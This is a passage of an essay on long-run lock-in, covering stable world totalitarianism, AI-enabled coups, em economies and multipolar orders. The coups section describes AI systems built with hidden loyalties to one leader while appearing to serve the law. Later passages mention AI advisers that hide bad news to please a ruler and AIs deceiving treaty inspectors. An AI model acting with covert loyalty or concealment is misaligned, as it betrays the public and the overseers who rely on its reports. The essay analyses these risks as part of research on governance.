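Copies of a ruler could also come into conflict with one another. Finnveden and colleagues observe that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. In a government made up of copies of Stalin, each would want to be in charge and would know how the others dealt with rivals. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of copied minds whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. But a ruler with no rivals could not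 rely on competition to produce this loyalty and would have to design it.

Finnveden and colleagues prefer newly designed AIs to copies of people. They also suggest having one central source interpret complex goals, because separate groups of AIs might develop slightly different values and then fight over them. That source could consist of several independent judges, so that corrupting one would not be enough. Across interstellar distances, however, every question would take years to reach the centre.

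### Absorbing or metastable

Tomasik compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around long enough may drop in, and it then stays there until an outside force knocks it out. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society opposed to lock-in would have to keep resisting it, while a few years under a government that favoured lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely. Suppose that each century an open society has a 1 per cent chance of locking in its values, and a locked-in society has a one in a million chance of becoming open again. In the long run, values would be locked in 99.99 per cent of the time, even though every lock-in would eventually end.

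A lock-in would be absorbing only if its hazard rate fell towards zero fast enough for the total hazard to be finite. The risk from random damage to the stored goals could meet this condition. Suppose an institution has eleven copies of its goals when it is a thousand years old, and adds two more each time its age doubles. Each addition cuts the yearly chance of most copies being wrong at least 25-fold, while the time until the next addition only doubles, so the total risk is finite. After a trillion years, the institution would need only 71 copies.

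Nobody can do the same calculation for shared flaws, misread goals or clever intruders, because nobody knows whether, or how quickly, the risk from these would fall. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a metastable state with a very small hazard is possible, but it doesn't establish that the state would be absorbing. Finnveden and colleagues' figure of 20 per cent doesn't change this, because it measures their confidence that trillion-year stability is feasible, not the chance that any particular institution would last.

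Experience could not soon show whether an institution would keep its goals for millions of years. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping them for even one million years, an institution would need a risk of losing them of no more than about 1 in 10 million per year. If one kept its goals for ten thousand years, the reasoning that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to human extinction would show only that this risk was probably below about 1 in 4,300 per year. Simulations could provide evidence faster, but only about situations that the testers had thought to include.

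## Stable totalitarianism

If an institution could keep its goals for millions of years, those goals could be cruel. The most commonly feared example is a world government that is totalitarian, like the regimes in George Orwell's *1984*, and that nobody can overthrow.

### What makes a regime totalitarian

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, treats totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy in which people's subservience is complete and enforced. An ordinary dictator wants obedience and may leave much of private life alone. But totalitarian rulers try to turn people with normal selfish concerns into willing servants, the economist Bryan Caplan writes in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008).

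Caplan traces the other features of totalitarian regimes to their aim of changing people. These regimes have an ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, a police force that uses terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Most people don't want to change, so the rulers threaten them, and people believe the threats only if the rulers carry out many of them. Because the state runs the economy, everyone depends on it for a living. Governments of this kind killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, about 65 million of them in Maoist China. Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power.

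A totalitarian regime can rule a single country, and a world government can be a democracy. The danger comes from combining the two.

Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds of dystopia by whether a few people, nobody or nearly everybody wants them. World totalitarianism is usually the kind that a few people want and force on the rest. It could become one that nobody wants if even senior officials came to hate the terror but each was afraid to be the first to propose ending it. It could also become one that nearly everybody wants if the rulers learned to control what their subjects wanted.

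### Why past regimes ended

Orwell listed four ways a ruling group can fall. Outsiders can conquer it, the masses can revolt against its bad government, a discontented middle group can grow strong enough to challenge it, or it can lose the will to rule. In Caplan's account, conquest ended one of the three main totalitarian regimes, and loss of will changed the other two.

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Stalin's eventual successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the party's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. As the veterans of Stalin's time grew old, the party had more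 trouble finding a reliable one to lead, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms led to much larger changes, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had broken up. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976, let farming become private in practice and moved towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

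Stalin and Mao were very secure while they starved millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so hardship did not bring their regimes down. Caplan concludes that the new leaders could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to do so.

He thinks they lost heart mainly because freer countries existed. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. Eventually it may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk. So a totalitarian government has to choose between exposing its future leaders to demoralizing influences and becoming dangerously weak.

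A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stop inventing without falling behind a rival. Stagnation might even make it safer, because a rule against all change is easier for officials to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. Such a government would therefore have both the power to enforce permanent stagnation and a motive to do so.

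New technology could counter the remaining causes of change. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists the inventions that worry Caplan: better surveillance, behavioural engineering to control citizens, and longer lives for leaders. It adds lie detectors, which could help a regime exclude anyone who isn't a true believer.

Screening successors could make a regime much more likely to last. If each ruler reigned for 25 years and each new one had a 5 per cent chance of being a reformer like Gorbachev, a regime would have only about a 13 per cent chance of going a thousand years, or 40 rulers, without a reformer. If lie detectors cut the chance of choosing a reformer to 1 per cent, the regime's chance would rise to 67 per cent, and rulers who never died would remove the need for successors.

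### What Caplan's 5 per cent means

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). The estimate allows for the possibility that no such government forms. He admitted that it involved guesswork.

80,000 Hours reports Caplan's estimate as a 5 per cent risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and considers the true risk much lower, since most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. But Caplan's estimate includes any such regime that lasts at least a thousand years. A government with an even chance of surviving each thousand years would have only about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten thousand, so someone could accept his 5 per cent and still think permanent totalitarianism very unlikely.

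His figure also requires less stability than it may seem to. If a totalitarian world government were certain to form and faced a constant risk of falling, an average lifetime of about 330 years would give it a 5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If it had only a one in four chance of forming, it would need an average lifetime of about 620 years for the same overall chance, compared with the 74 years that the Soviet Communists held power.

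### How a few people might take control

Fear could lead people to accept a totalitarian government. Caplan observes that fascists and communists both believed the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could overcome. He worries that a new threat, such as engineered diseases, might persuade governments to unite and watch everyone, so he opposes merging nations into larger unions. 80,000 Hours replies that more unity could also help prevent catastrophes, and is unsure how to weigh the two risks.

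A small group might also seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight, civil servants have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy going, so each group has some power to refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development could weaken this restraint in three ways:

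- **Loyalty to one leader:** a head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obeyed only that leader. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little.
- **Hidden loyalty:** the head of an AI project could have its systems built to serve him secretly while they appeared to serve the law. These systems might then help design later ones with the same hidden loyalty.
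- **Exclusive access:** a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power until they were able to stage a coup.

Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in established democracies. They recommend that AI projects test their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

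Even without a coup, people could lose the power to resist a government by withholding their cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. This would not necessarily produce a tyrant, but people would have little bargaining power if one appeared.

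*Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026) estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. A writer for Forethought's newsletter posted it on the forum LessWrong under the name nonplus. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It combines intuitive guesses about the overall chances with a simple model built on more detailed guesses, and its ranges are wide.

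Most of this risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders take power by themselves add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

The 23 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 per cent chance of being solved if it does, the chance of reaching this outcome with aligned superintelligence is about 9 per cent. The figure also doesn't measure the risk of totalitarianism, since two dozen people could control the future and still leave everyone else fairly free. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining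 Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets a stricter standard, under which a small group must severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched. Even this standard doesn't require an official ideology or a secret police.

### What the record of autocracy is worth

Totalitarian rule has been short so far. Counting from when each regime took power, it lasted 12 years in Germany, 27 in China under Mao and 36 in the Soviet Union under Lenin and Stalin. If such regimes lasted 75 years on average, about as long as the whole Soviet period, and faced a constant risk of falling, one would have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

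North Korea is a partial exception. Its ruling family has held power since 1948 and has managed two successions, despite bordering a far richer country. It has also acquired nuclear weapons, which make it dangerous for stronger countries to intervene. A hermit kingdom can evidently last for several generations, though this doesn't refute Caplan's prediction that its neighbours would overwhelm it in the long run. Caplan also notes that ordinary authoritarian government has been quite durable. Many such governments provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials have less reason to envy other countries.

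Sandberg found that a cure for ageing would have done little to prolong the average dictator's rule, which seems to conflict with Caplan's view that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Both could be right, because totalitarian rulers such as Stalin and Mao had crushed their opponents so thoroughly that only death removed them from power. A cure for ageing might therefore prolong totalitarian rule a great deal.

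Past totalitarian regimes are a poor guide to how long a future world regime would last. There are very few cases, and Caplan points out that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one, because the events were so closely connected. Every past regime also had foreign rivals, mortal rulers and an economy that needed human workers. *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall. A world government with loyal machines and ageless rulers might escape all three. But nobody has governed the whole world, so such a regime might have weaknesses not seen in smaller ones.

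### Ways out

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could give up power or think carefully about what to do with it, but he expects the people who seek such power to be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Security might make some of them kinder, because a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have less reason for purges like the one in which Stalin killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938 to rid the party and society of opposition. Such a ruler might still never step down. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that the people in charge would probably use their advantage in AI to entrench themselves further.

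If several people shared power, they might turn on one another. If 25 people ruled together and each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of trying to oust the rest, the first attempt would come after only about 40 years on average. But a successful plotter would probably keep the means of control, and might then rule alone. Even a complete reversal of policy might not bring freedom. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass.

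Distance could break up a regime that spread among the stars. A colony many light-years from the capital would have years to prepare before an army could arrive, and MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. A free colony would also give the regime's officials another society to compare with their own, and Caplan thinks such comparisons demoralized earlier regimes. However, the defensive advantage would also protect a colonial governor who was as cruel as the ruler at home. A cautious regime could avoid the risk of a breakup by forbidding anyone to leave.

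The regime might also make a disastrous mistake. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler made his own defeat certain by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames such errors partly on concentrated power and partly on fear, because reporting bad news in a totalitarian state can seem disloyal. AI advisers would not fear prison, and MacAskill expects advanced AI to make rulers much better at prediction. But AI advisers designed to please the ruler might hide bad news too.

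Without foreign enemies, a mistake would be less likely to bring the regime down, though it could still kill a great many people. If the regime ignored warnings about an engineered disease, for example, humanity might go extinct. Caplan adds that totalitarian governments can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, because they can devote a whole economy to one purpose, as Stalin did to build nuclear weapons.

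In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord explains that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if it is possible to escape and does not last for millions of years. It has to leave humanity much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse afterwards than to recover its potential. If it leaves all of humanity's chances of success open once it ends, he calls it a dark age. His "unrecoverable" dystopias therefore include metastable regimes as well as absorbing ones.

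### Tyranny without terror

Rulers need terror only while people might rebel. A ruler whose subjects had been designed to love the regime would not need it, so, as MacAskill points out, a global dictatorship would not have to be totalitarian. 80,000 Hours suggests that rulers of digital minds could also reset a simulated society to a point before they lost control of it, which would help if the design was imperfect.

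A regime that could design its subjects to love their ruler would have the loyalty that totalitarian rulers have sought, and would no longer need prisons or police to enforce it. The regime would also be harder to escape, because nobody would want to leave and there would be no disillusioned subjects to become reformers. Subjects might still fight over what the ruler wanted, and the ruler's own goals might change unless technology could preserve them.

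Totalitarianism could be short-lived and still decide the long-run future. Suppose that in each century a totalitarian world government has a 10 per cent chance of falling and a 30 per cent chance of replacing its unwilling subjects with willing ones. Its rule by terror would last two and a half centuries on average, and in three cases out of four it would end because no unwilling subjects remained.

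## Lasting orders with many powers

Perhaps no would-be world tyrant will ever defeat every rival. In a *multipolar order*, several independent powers persist and none can control the rest. The world has always been like this, and it could stay so in two ways. One is open competition, in which powers and populations keep gaining and losing ground, and whatever grows fastest spreads. The other is a frozen division, in which every power is safe inside its borders and each power's share hardly changes.

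Open competition can lead a species to an outcome that few of its members wanted. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the spread of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food per acre and so supported more people. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

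### Copying workers until wages reach the floor

In a *Malthusian equilibrium*, population grows until the typical member earns only enough to subsist. Most people lived this way before industrialization, as have almost all animals. Incomes rose in modern times because economies grew faster than people could raise and train children. Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2009), put the median income at roughly five times subsistence. He expected incomes to fall again eventually, because either economic growth would slow or someone would find a much faster way to make people.

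Copying software would be one such way. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload, a digital mind copied from her brain. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her possessions, spouse or job, but would have all her training and could begin work at once. If she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, she may well agree, and may agree again the next day.

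Suppose the lawyer earns 1.00 an hour and costs 0.10 an hour to run, including hardware and energy. A copy would earn 0.90 an hour more than it costs, so investors would lend it the money to get started. As copies multiply, they have to accept lower wages to find work. If employers want four times as many of these lawyers whenever the wage halves, they will hire a million at 1.00, four million at 0.50 and 100 million at 0.10. Copying then stops, because one more copy would earn less than it costs to run. Total wages have risen tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million an hour, but each lawyer earns a tenth as much.

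This could happen even if most lawyers disliked the idea. If nearly all of them refused to make copies for less than 0.50 but one would accept 0.15, she could keep copying herself until the wage was close to 0.15. Many of the others would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of her. Hanson therefore distinguishes between wages that stop falling because hardly any capable upload thinks another copy is worth making and wages that stop falling because workers could not get by on less. He expects reluctance to make copies to fade over time, since the uploads who accept the lowest wages make the most copies.

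Wages would stay somewhat above the cost of hardware because, Hanson told Gizmodo, they would also have to cover each copy's share of the cost of training, plus whatever it took to get two productive minds to compete for the job. If training a lawyer cost 50,000 and each copy worked 10,000 hours, training would add 0.50 an hour to the wage with ten copies, but only 0.005 with a thousand. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once about 1,000 people had become "ems" (his later word for uploads) and competed for work, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. For the lawyer, that means no more than about 0.40 an hour.

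Cheaper computers would not help these workers. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines raise human wages at first by making people more productive, but once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. An em's wage would likewise fall with its running costs, leaving it enough to exist but little for anything else.

### What selection would favour

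Hanson thinks the minds that copied themselves most eagerly would be numerous only for a while, because they would make copies that didn't earn enough to support themselves. Over many rounds of copying, competition would favour lineages that got the highest long-term return on everything they spent, whether on copies, training or rest. Their members would take a holiday if it made them more productive afterwards, but not merely because they enjoyed it.

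A small difference in growth rates is enough for one lineage to outgrow another. Suppose two lineages of equal size each earn a return of 5 per cent per period. One reinvests all of it and grows by 5 per cent, while the other spends a fifth of it on music, friends and idleness and grows by 4 per cent. After 1,000 periods the first is about 14,000 times as large as the second. Neither could grow that fast for so long, since the first would have grown more than 10²¹-fold. But if shortages held both back equally, the ratio between them would be the same. A thrifty lineage that began with one mind for every million in the other would catch up after about 1,440 periods.

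Attitudes to death might change too. Hanson describes a gamble in which a copy will probably run out of money and lose its hardware, but might make a fortune. A person who saw that loss as death would refuse, but one who saw it as losing a day's memories, like forgetting a drunken party, would accept. Lineages with the second attitude could take many profitable risks that others turned down.

In 2004, Bostrom described two ways in which competition of this kind could remove what makes life valuable. In one, uploads use standardized software for the parts of their thinking it does better, first arithmetic, then planning, and so on. Eventually the most efficient businesses consist only of such modules, and perhaps nobody is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but stop playing, joking and making art. These activities may have evolved partly to show off abilities. If an inspector could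 certify those abilities directly, the displays would be wasted effort.

Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent these outcomes. In a later note, he wrote that a singleton could do so by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function", that is, by changing which traits help a lineage grow. For example, it could tax away a fifth of the thrifty lineage's return. Both lineages would then grow by 4 per cent, and music and idleness would no longer be a handicap.

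Shulman adds that competition could force minds to make reckless changes to themselves. If a change raised productivity but carried some risk of causing insanity or altering a mind's values, minds that refused it might no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware.

### Waiting to spend

One reply, which Assadi traces to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, is that people with almost any aims have the same reason to save. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people needs resources, and so does someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both care enough about the distant future, both will reinvest everything and grow by 5 per cent. Competition would remove the lineage that spends a fifth of its income now, but it would favour neither of the other two. On this view, selection favours patience but does not determine what patient people eventually do with their wealth.

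This is a good answer to the claim that competition must favour empty values, but it has limits. Some of what we value may slow a lineage's growth simply by being kept, even when it isn't indulged. If the capacity for joy reduced a lineage's growth from 5 to 4.95 per cent per period, a rival growing at 5 per cent would outnumber it by nearly 14,000 to 1 after 20,000 periods. The lineage could store a description of joyful minds, run joyless ones while it competed and bring the joyful ones back later, but the joyless minds would have to want to do so.

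The argument also requires a time when the patient can enjoy what they have saved. As long as competition continues, whoever begins to enjoy their savings starts to fall behind. Assadi therefore connects the argument to a future in which defence is so easy that the patient can safely stop competing, but doubts whether people would be willing to wait that long.

People who care about the long term are not necessarily altruists. *Should we expect the future to be good* restates Christiano's argument in terms of the former, because the claim that altruists would gain influence is much less plausible. Even then, the paper disputes all three of his premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson makes the related point that someone who builds a useful bridge helps civilization as a whole, but people like them will become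 a smaller part of it if the work leaves them with fewer descendants than their neighbours.

### Copies that act as one

The lawyers in Hanson's example drive down their own wages because each decides separately whether to make another copy. Shulman expects competition to favour self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls "superorganisms". The members of such a group could decide together when to stop making copies.

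If all the lawyers belonged to one superorganism and nobody else could do their job, the group would profit most by stopping at 25 million copies. The wage would then be 0.20, twice the running cost, and the group would have 2.5 million an hour left to spend as it liked. At 100 million copies it would have nothing left. Shulman compares this to a software company that protects its profits by limiting copies of its product, except that the superorganism would not need a court to restrain its members.

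The members' lives might be very short. A superorganism could save a worker's state when she was fresh and concentrating well, start a copy for each brief task, and delete the copy as soon as the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times for work that takes less than an hour. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best pupils. A mind that cared about its own survival would object, so groups of such minds would be at a disadvantage.

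A superorganism could therefore restrain copying within itself, but it would still have to compete with other superorganisms. If a rival lineage could do the same legal work, it would undercut the wage of 0.20, and wages for both would drift back towards 0.10. Shulman also fears that such groups would be more willing to go to war. Ordinary people would think a surprise attack catastrophic if it destroyed the enemy but retaliation killed 90 per cent of their own population, whereas a superorganism could regard its dead as copies to replace using captured hardware.

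Hanson doubts that the groups would become very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that organisms and small teams are often loyal to a common purpose, while nations and species are much less so. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and correcting them all could be expensive. Constantly replacing them with one central version would keep them alike but lose much of what they had learned. He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits. For example, a copy could agree before it began that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its upkeep.

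Nobody has tested either view on copied minds. Hanson's evidence comes from creatures that cannot inspect one another's brains or restore themselves from an earlier copy, so loyalty might extend further among copied minds than his evidence suggests. But a group does not need to span the world to outcompete individuals, and Shulman's argument that superorganisms would do well is stronger than his argument that they would join into one.

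### Property and rules about copying

Low wages need not make everybody poor, because some people would own shares or land. Hanson expects uploads to increase total wealth so much that these owners could stop working and still get richer. They might live on indefinitely and refuse to copy themselves. The lineage that spends a fifth of its return is in this position. Its share of the world's wealth shrinks to one part in 14,000, but its absolute wealth keeps growing. Hanson calls the future of such families "rich but marginalized".

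Whether competition destroys what we value depends heavily on whether property is secure. A lineage that enjoys music will dwindle in importance but will not disappear, unless the majority can take what it owns. Hanson thinks theft on this scale is unlikely among people who live and trade together. Short people could band together to kill tall people, he says, but they don't, partly because blond people might be the next victims. He warns against segregating uploads or treating them as property, since revolts and wars are more common between groups that live apart. His argument is persuasive for groups that need each other, but less so for a tiny minority that lives on its investments.

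Governments could also slow the copying. Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them, and use the money to compensate people who lost their jobs. Minimum wages could keep workers above subsistence, but jurisdictions that had them would still have to compete with those that didn't. Jurisdictions that grew more slowly could soon fall decisively behind, because Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks. If two countries started equal, and one doubled its economy every month while a more cautious one took two months, the first would be 64 times as large after a year. Global rules would avoid this, though he thinks they would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

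A group can sometimes keep a common rule without a central ruler. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited the number of licences in the 1970s, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones, and they watched one another for cheating. However, an extra copy running in a private data centre is much harder to see than an unlicensed boat.

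Assadi concludes that humanity has three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. This is a broader list than Bostrom's. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are missing, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. Someone who gave each an even chance of failing, given that those before it had failed, would have to put the risk at 12.5 per cent or more. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, they would need to think that each had nearly an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. (These figures assume that humanity doesn't die out or lose power to AI first.)

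### Whether a subsistence life is a bad one

Hanson denies that the workers in his Malthusian world would be miserable. In *The Age of Em*, they are poor in that they have little to spare, but software does not have to go hungry, fall ill or feel pain. They work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, which cost little to provide. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task, and they think of ending as something they will not remember rather than as death. Hanson says that being an em seems good to most ems.

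Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging such a life by imagining ourselves in it. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but an em might feel quite differently. Bostrom thinks how people feel while they work today is somewhat more relevant.

The ems' own approval is weak evidence, though, because the process that created them selected minds that would accept such a life. Competition rewards output, whatever feeling produces it. Assadi notes that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work or to be more afraid of doing it badly. If fear made a worker 1 per cent more productive than joy did, frightened workers would become more common, and they might still prefer existing to not existing. Hanson gives good reasons to think that poverty need not involve physical suffering, but not to think that the most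 efficient minds would be happy.

### Dividing the stars

A frozen division depends on *defence-dominance*, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. MacAskill points out that such periods have always been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks advanced technology might give defenders a much stronger and more lasting advantage, especially between star systems.

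In an order of equal powers, each member is safe from all the others combined only if the defender's advantage is greater than the number of other members. With 100 powers, for example, if an attacker had to use ten times the defender's resources to win, no power could conquer another alone, but eleven could combine against one, take its resources and move on to the next. If the attacker had to use a hundred times as much, even the other 99 together could not defeat a single power.

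Unequal growth could still undo the arrangement. If defence had a hundredfold advantage, a power growing by 5 per cent per period could overwhelm a neighbour growing by 4 per cent after about 480 periods. A division can therefore last only if growth slows everywhere. Growth probably would slow, because each star system contains a limited amount of matter and energy, and inventions would run out at technological maturity.

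Under strong defence-dominance, whoever receives a star system might keep it indefinitely. MacAskill considers three ways to allocate star systems. If the rule is "finders keepers", the most powerful groups when settlement begins will get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, so temporary wealth could lead to permanent power. An official formula might be fairer, but its mistakes could also last. Owners could trade or give away their systems later, but the final shares would still depend heavily on the initial ones.

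Trade gives patient lineages another way to win. Strong defences prevent conquest but not sales, so a lineage that saved for a million years might buy out neighbours who preferred to spend sooner. To keep many powers in existence, the settlers might need a rule against selling too much to one buyer.

A frozen division does not guarantee good lives inside the borders. One ruler might allow unlimited copying until everyone lived at subsistence, while another might limit the population and let people enjoy their wealth. Without open competition, neither would have to imitate the other. Patient lineages could finally start to spend their savings in this period of safety, provided they still wanted the same things.

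### Treaties that machines enforce

Where defence alone isn't enough, powers might rely on agreements. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, explains why even rational states sometimes fight when they could bargain. They may disagree about who would win, because each conceals its strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose two powers dispute 100 star systems, and a war would ruin 20 of them. If the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning all that remains, it can expect 48 systems from a war, and the weaker can expect 32. Dividing the 100 systems 60 to 40 would be better for both. But the stronger power might then use its gains to build more ships and raise its chance of winning to 75 per cent. The weaker could then expect only 20 systems from a war, so it might have to surrender some of its 40 to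 avoid one. If it foresees this, it may prefer to fight at once, while it can still expect 32.

MacAskill suggests that AI could make the bargain binding. The two powers would write a treaty and design all their military and police AIs to obey it. Each would need to verify that the other's AIs had the treaty as their goal, which might become possible if people learned to read an AI's aims from its internal workings. If the stronger power later ordered an attack, its own forces would refuse. Both sides might welcome such a treaty because it would spare them a war, though they need not make it permanent.

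Shulman describes a different kind of enforcement for governments made up of copied minds. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program that everyone could examine. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently, but could send only public messages too short to hide a code. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home. Each side could then admit inspectors without giving its rival a way to spy.

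Even so, verification would be hard. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition for harmful code that looks innocent, programmers had to write a program to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The winning entry seemed to work normally, but it could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material in it. A country could have used such a trick to get credit for dismantling fake weapons. Assadi notes that a more rigorous programming language might have prevented this trick, but that people could still misunderstand a program they had written together.

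Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show one another their code and prove that they would keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if such AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be about as hard for them to read as our brains are for us, and better technology could help deceivers as well as inspectors.

A treaty that worked perfectly might also end the multipolar order. If its AIs could overrule every signatory on war, territory and taxes, they would be the highest authority and the world would have a singleton. Shulman expects joint inspections could grow into a singleton. A treaty that only protected existing borders would leave the powers more independent, though the distinction between a singleton and a group of independent powers is not always clear. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state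 or several between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation were in force.

### Whether either order is absorbing

Open competition can end when one competitor wins. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15. A similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95, which might be enough to conquer the rest unless defence was very strong. Competitors might also tire of the race and agree to stop it. Either event could happen in any century, so open competition looks metastable at best.

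Competition could return, however, if a world government broke up. Even a government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time the Earth should stay habitable. Competition and unity might then alternate, and if nothing else could end the cycle, the two together would form an absorbing set even though neither was absorbing by itself.

Judging by earlier eras, Hanson guesses that the age of ems might last only a year or two, though a typical em, running a thousand times as fast as a human, would experience that as a millennium or two. Other kinds of artificial mind would probably replace ems after that, so he does not present their age as an end state. The Malthusian condition could outlast ems, since he expects people in the distant future to be poor again, whatever they are made of.

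A single new weapon could end a frozen division. If each of 100 powers had a one in a million chance per century of inventing one that overcame every defence, the division would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. The sea protected the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers in the Indian Ocean, from farming peoples until people elsewhere invented better ships, which the islanders could have done nothing to stop.

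Technological maturity would remove this danger, but the powers could never be quite certain they had reached it. Anyone who suspected one more weapon was possible would have a strong reason to look for it in secret. A frozen division is therefore probably metastable too, though it might last far longer than open competition.

The expansion of the universe may eventually create a more reliable border. In tens of billions of years, it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Powers in different groups could then never conquer one another, whatever they invented, but those within the same group would have no such protection.

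## Turning inward: virtual worlds, transcension and aestivation

Most accounts of why a civilization might stop wanting more territory began as answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. In these accounts, technological species might survive but stop expanding because they prefer virtual worlds, move into ever denser computers, or go dormant until the universe is colder.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord complain that people adopt such ideas because they would explain the silence, without independent evidence for them. They also find that we may well be alone in the observable universe, given how little we know about how often life and intelligence arise. If we are alone, the empty sky is not evidence about whether civilizations turn inward.

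### Simulated success

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) suggests that clever aliens get addicted to computer games rather than blowing themselves up. Animals want things that used to go with reproductive success, such as sweet food and attractive mates, rather than reproductive success itself. Technology can supply these cues without the results, usually for less money or effort. A soft drink costs less than fresh juice, and filming a space adventure is much easier than colonizing a galaxy.

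Miller thinks such products improve faster than our resistance to them. He expects every technological species to face this "Great Temptation", and most to die out gradually as they spend more on their pleasures and less on their children. As evidence, he notes that the companies receiving the most patents in 2005 included IBM, Canon and Micron, but not Boeing or Toyota. This is weak support, since offices and laboratories also use printers and memory chips. Falling birth rates fit his story better, but people have fewer children for many reasons.

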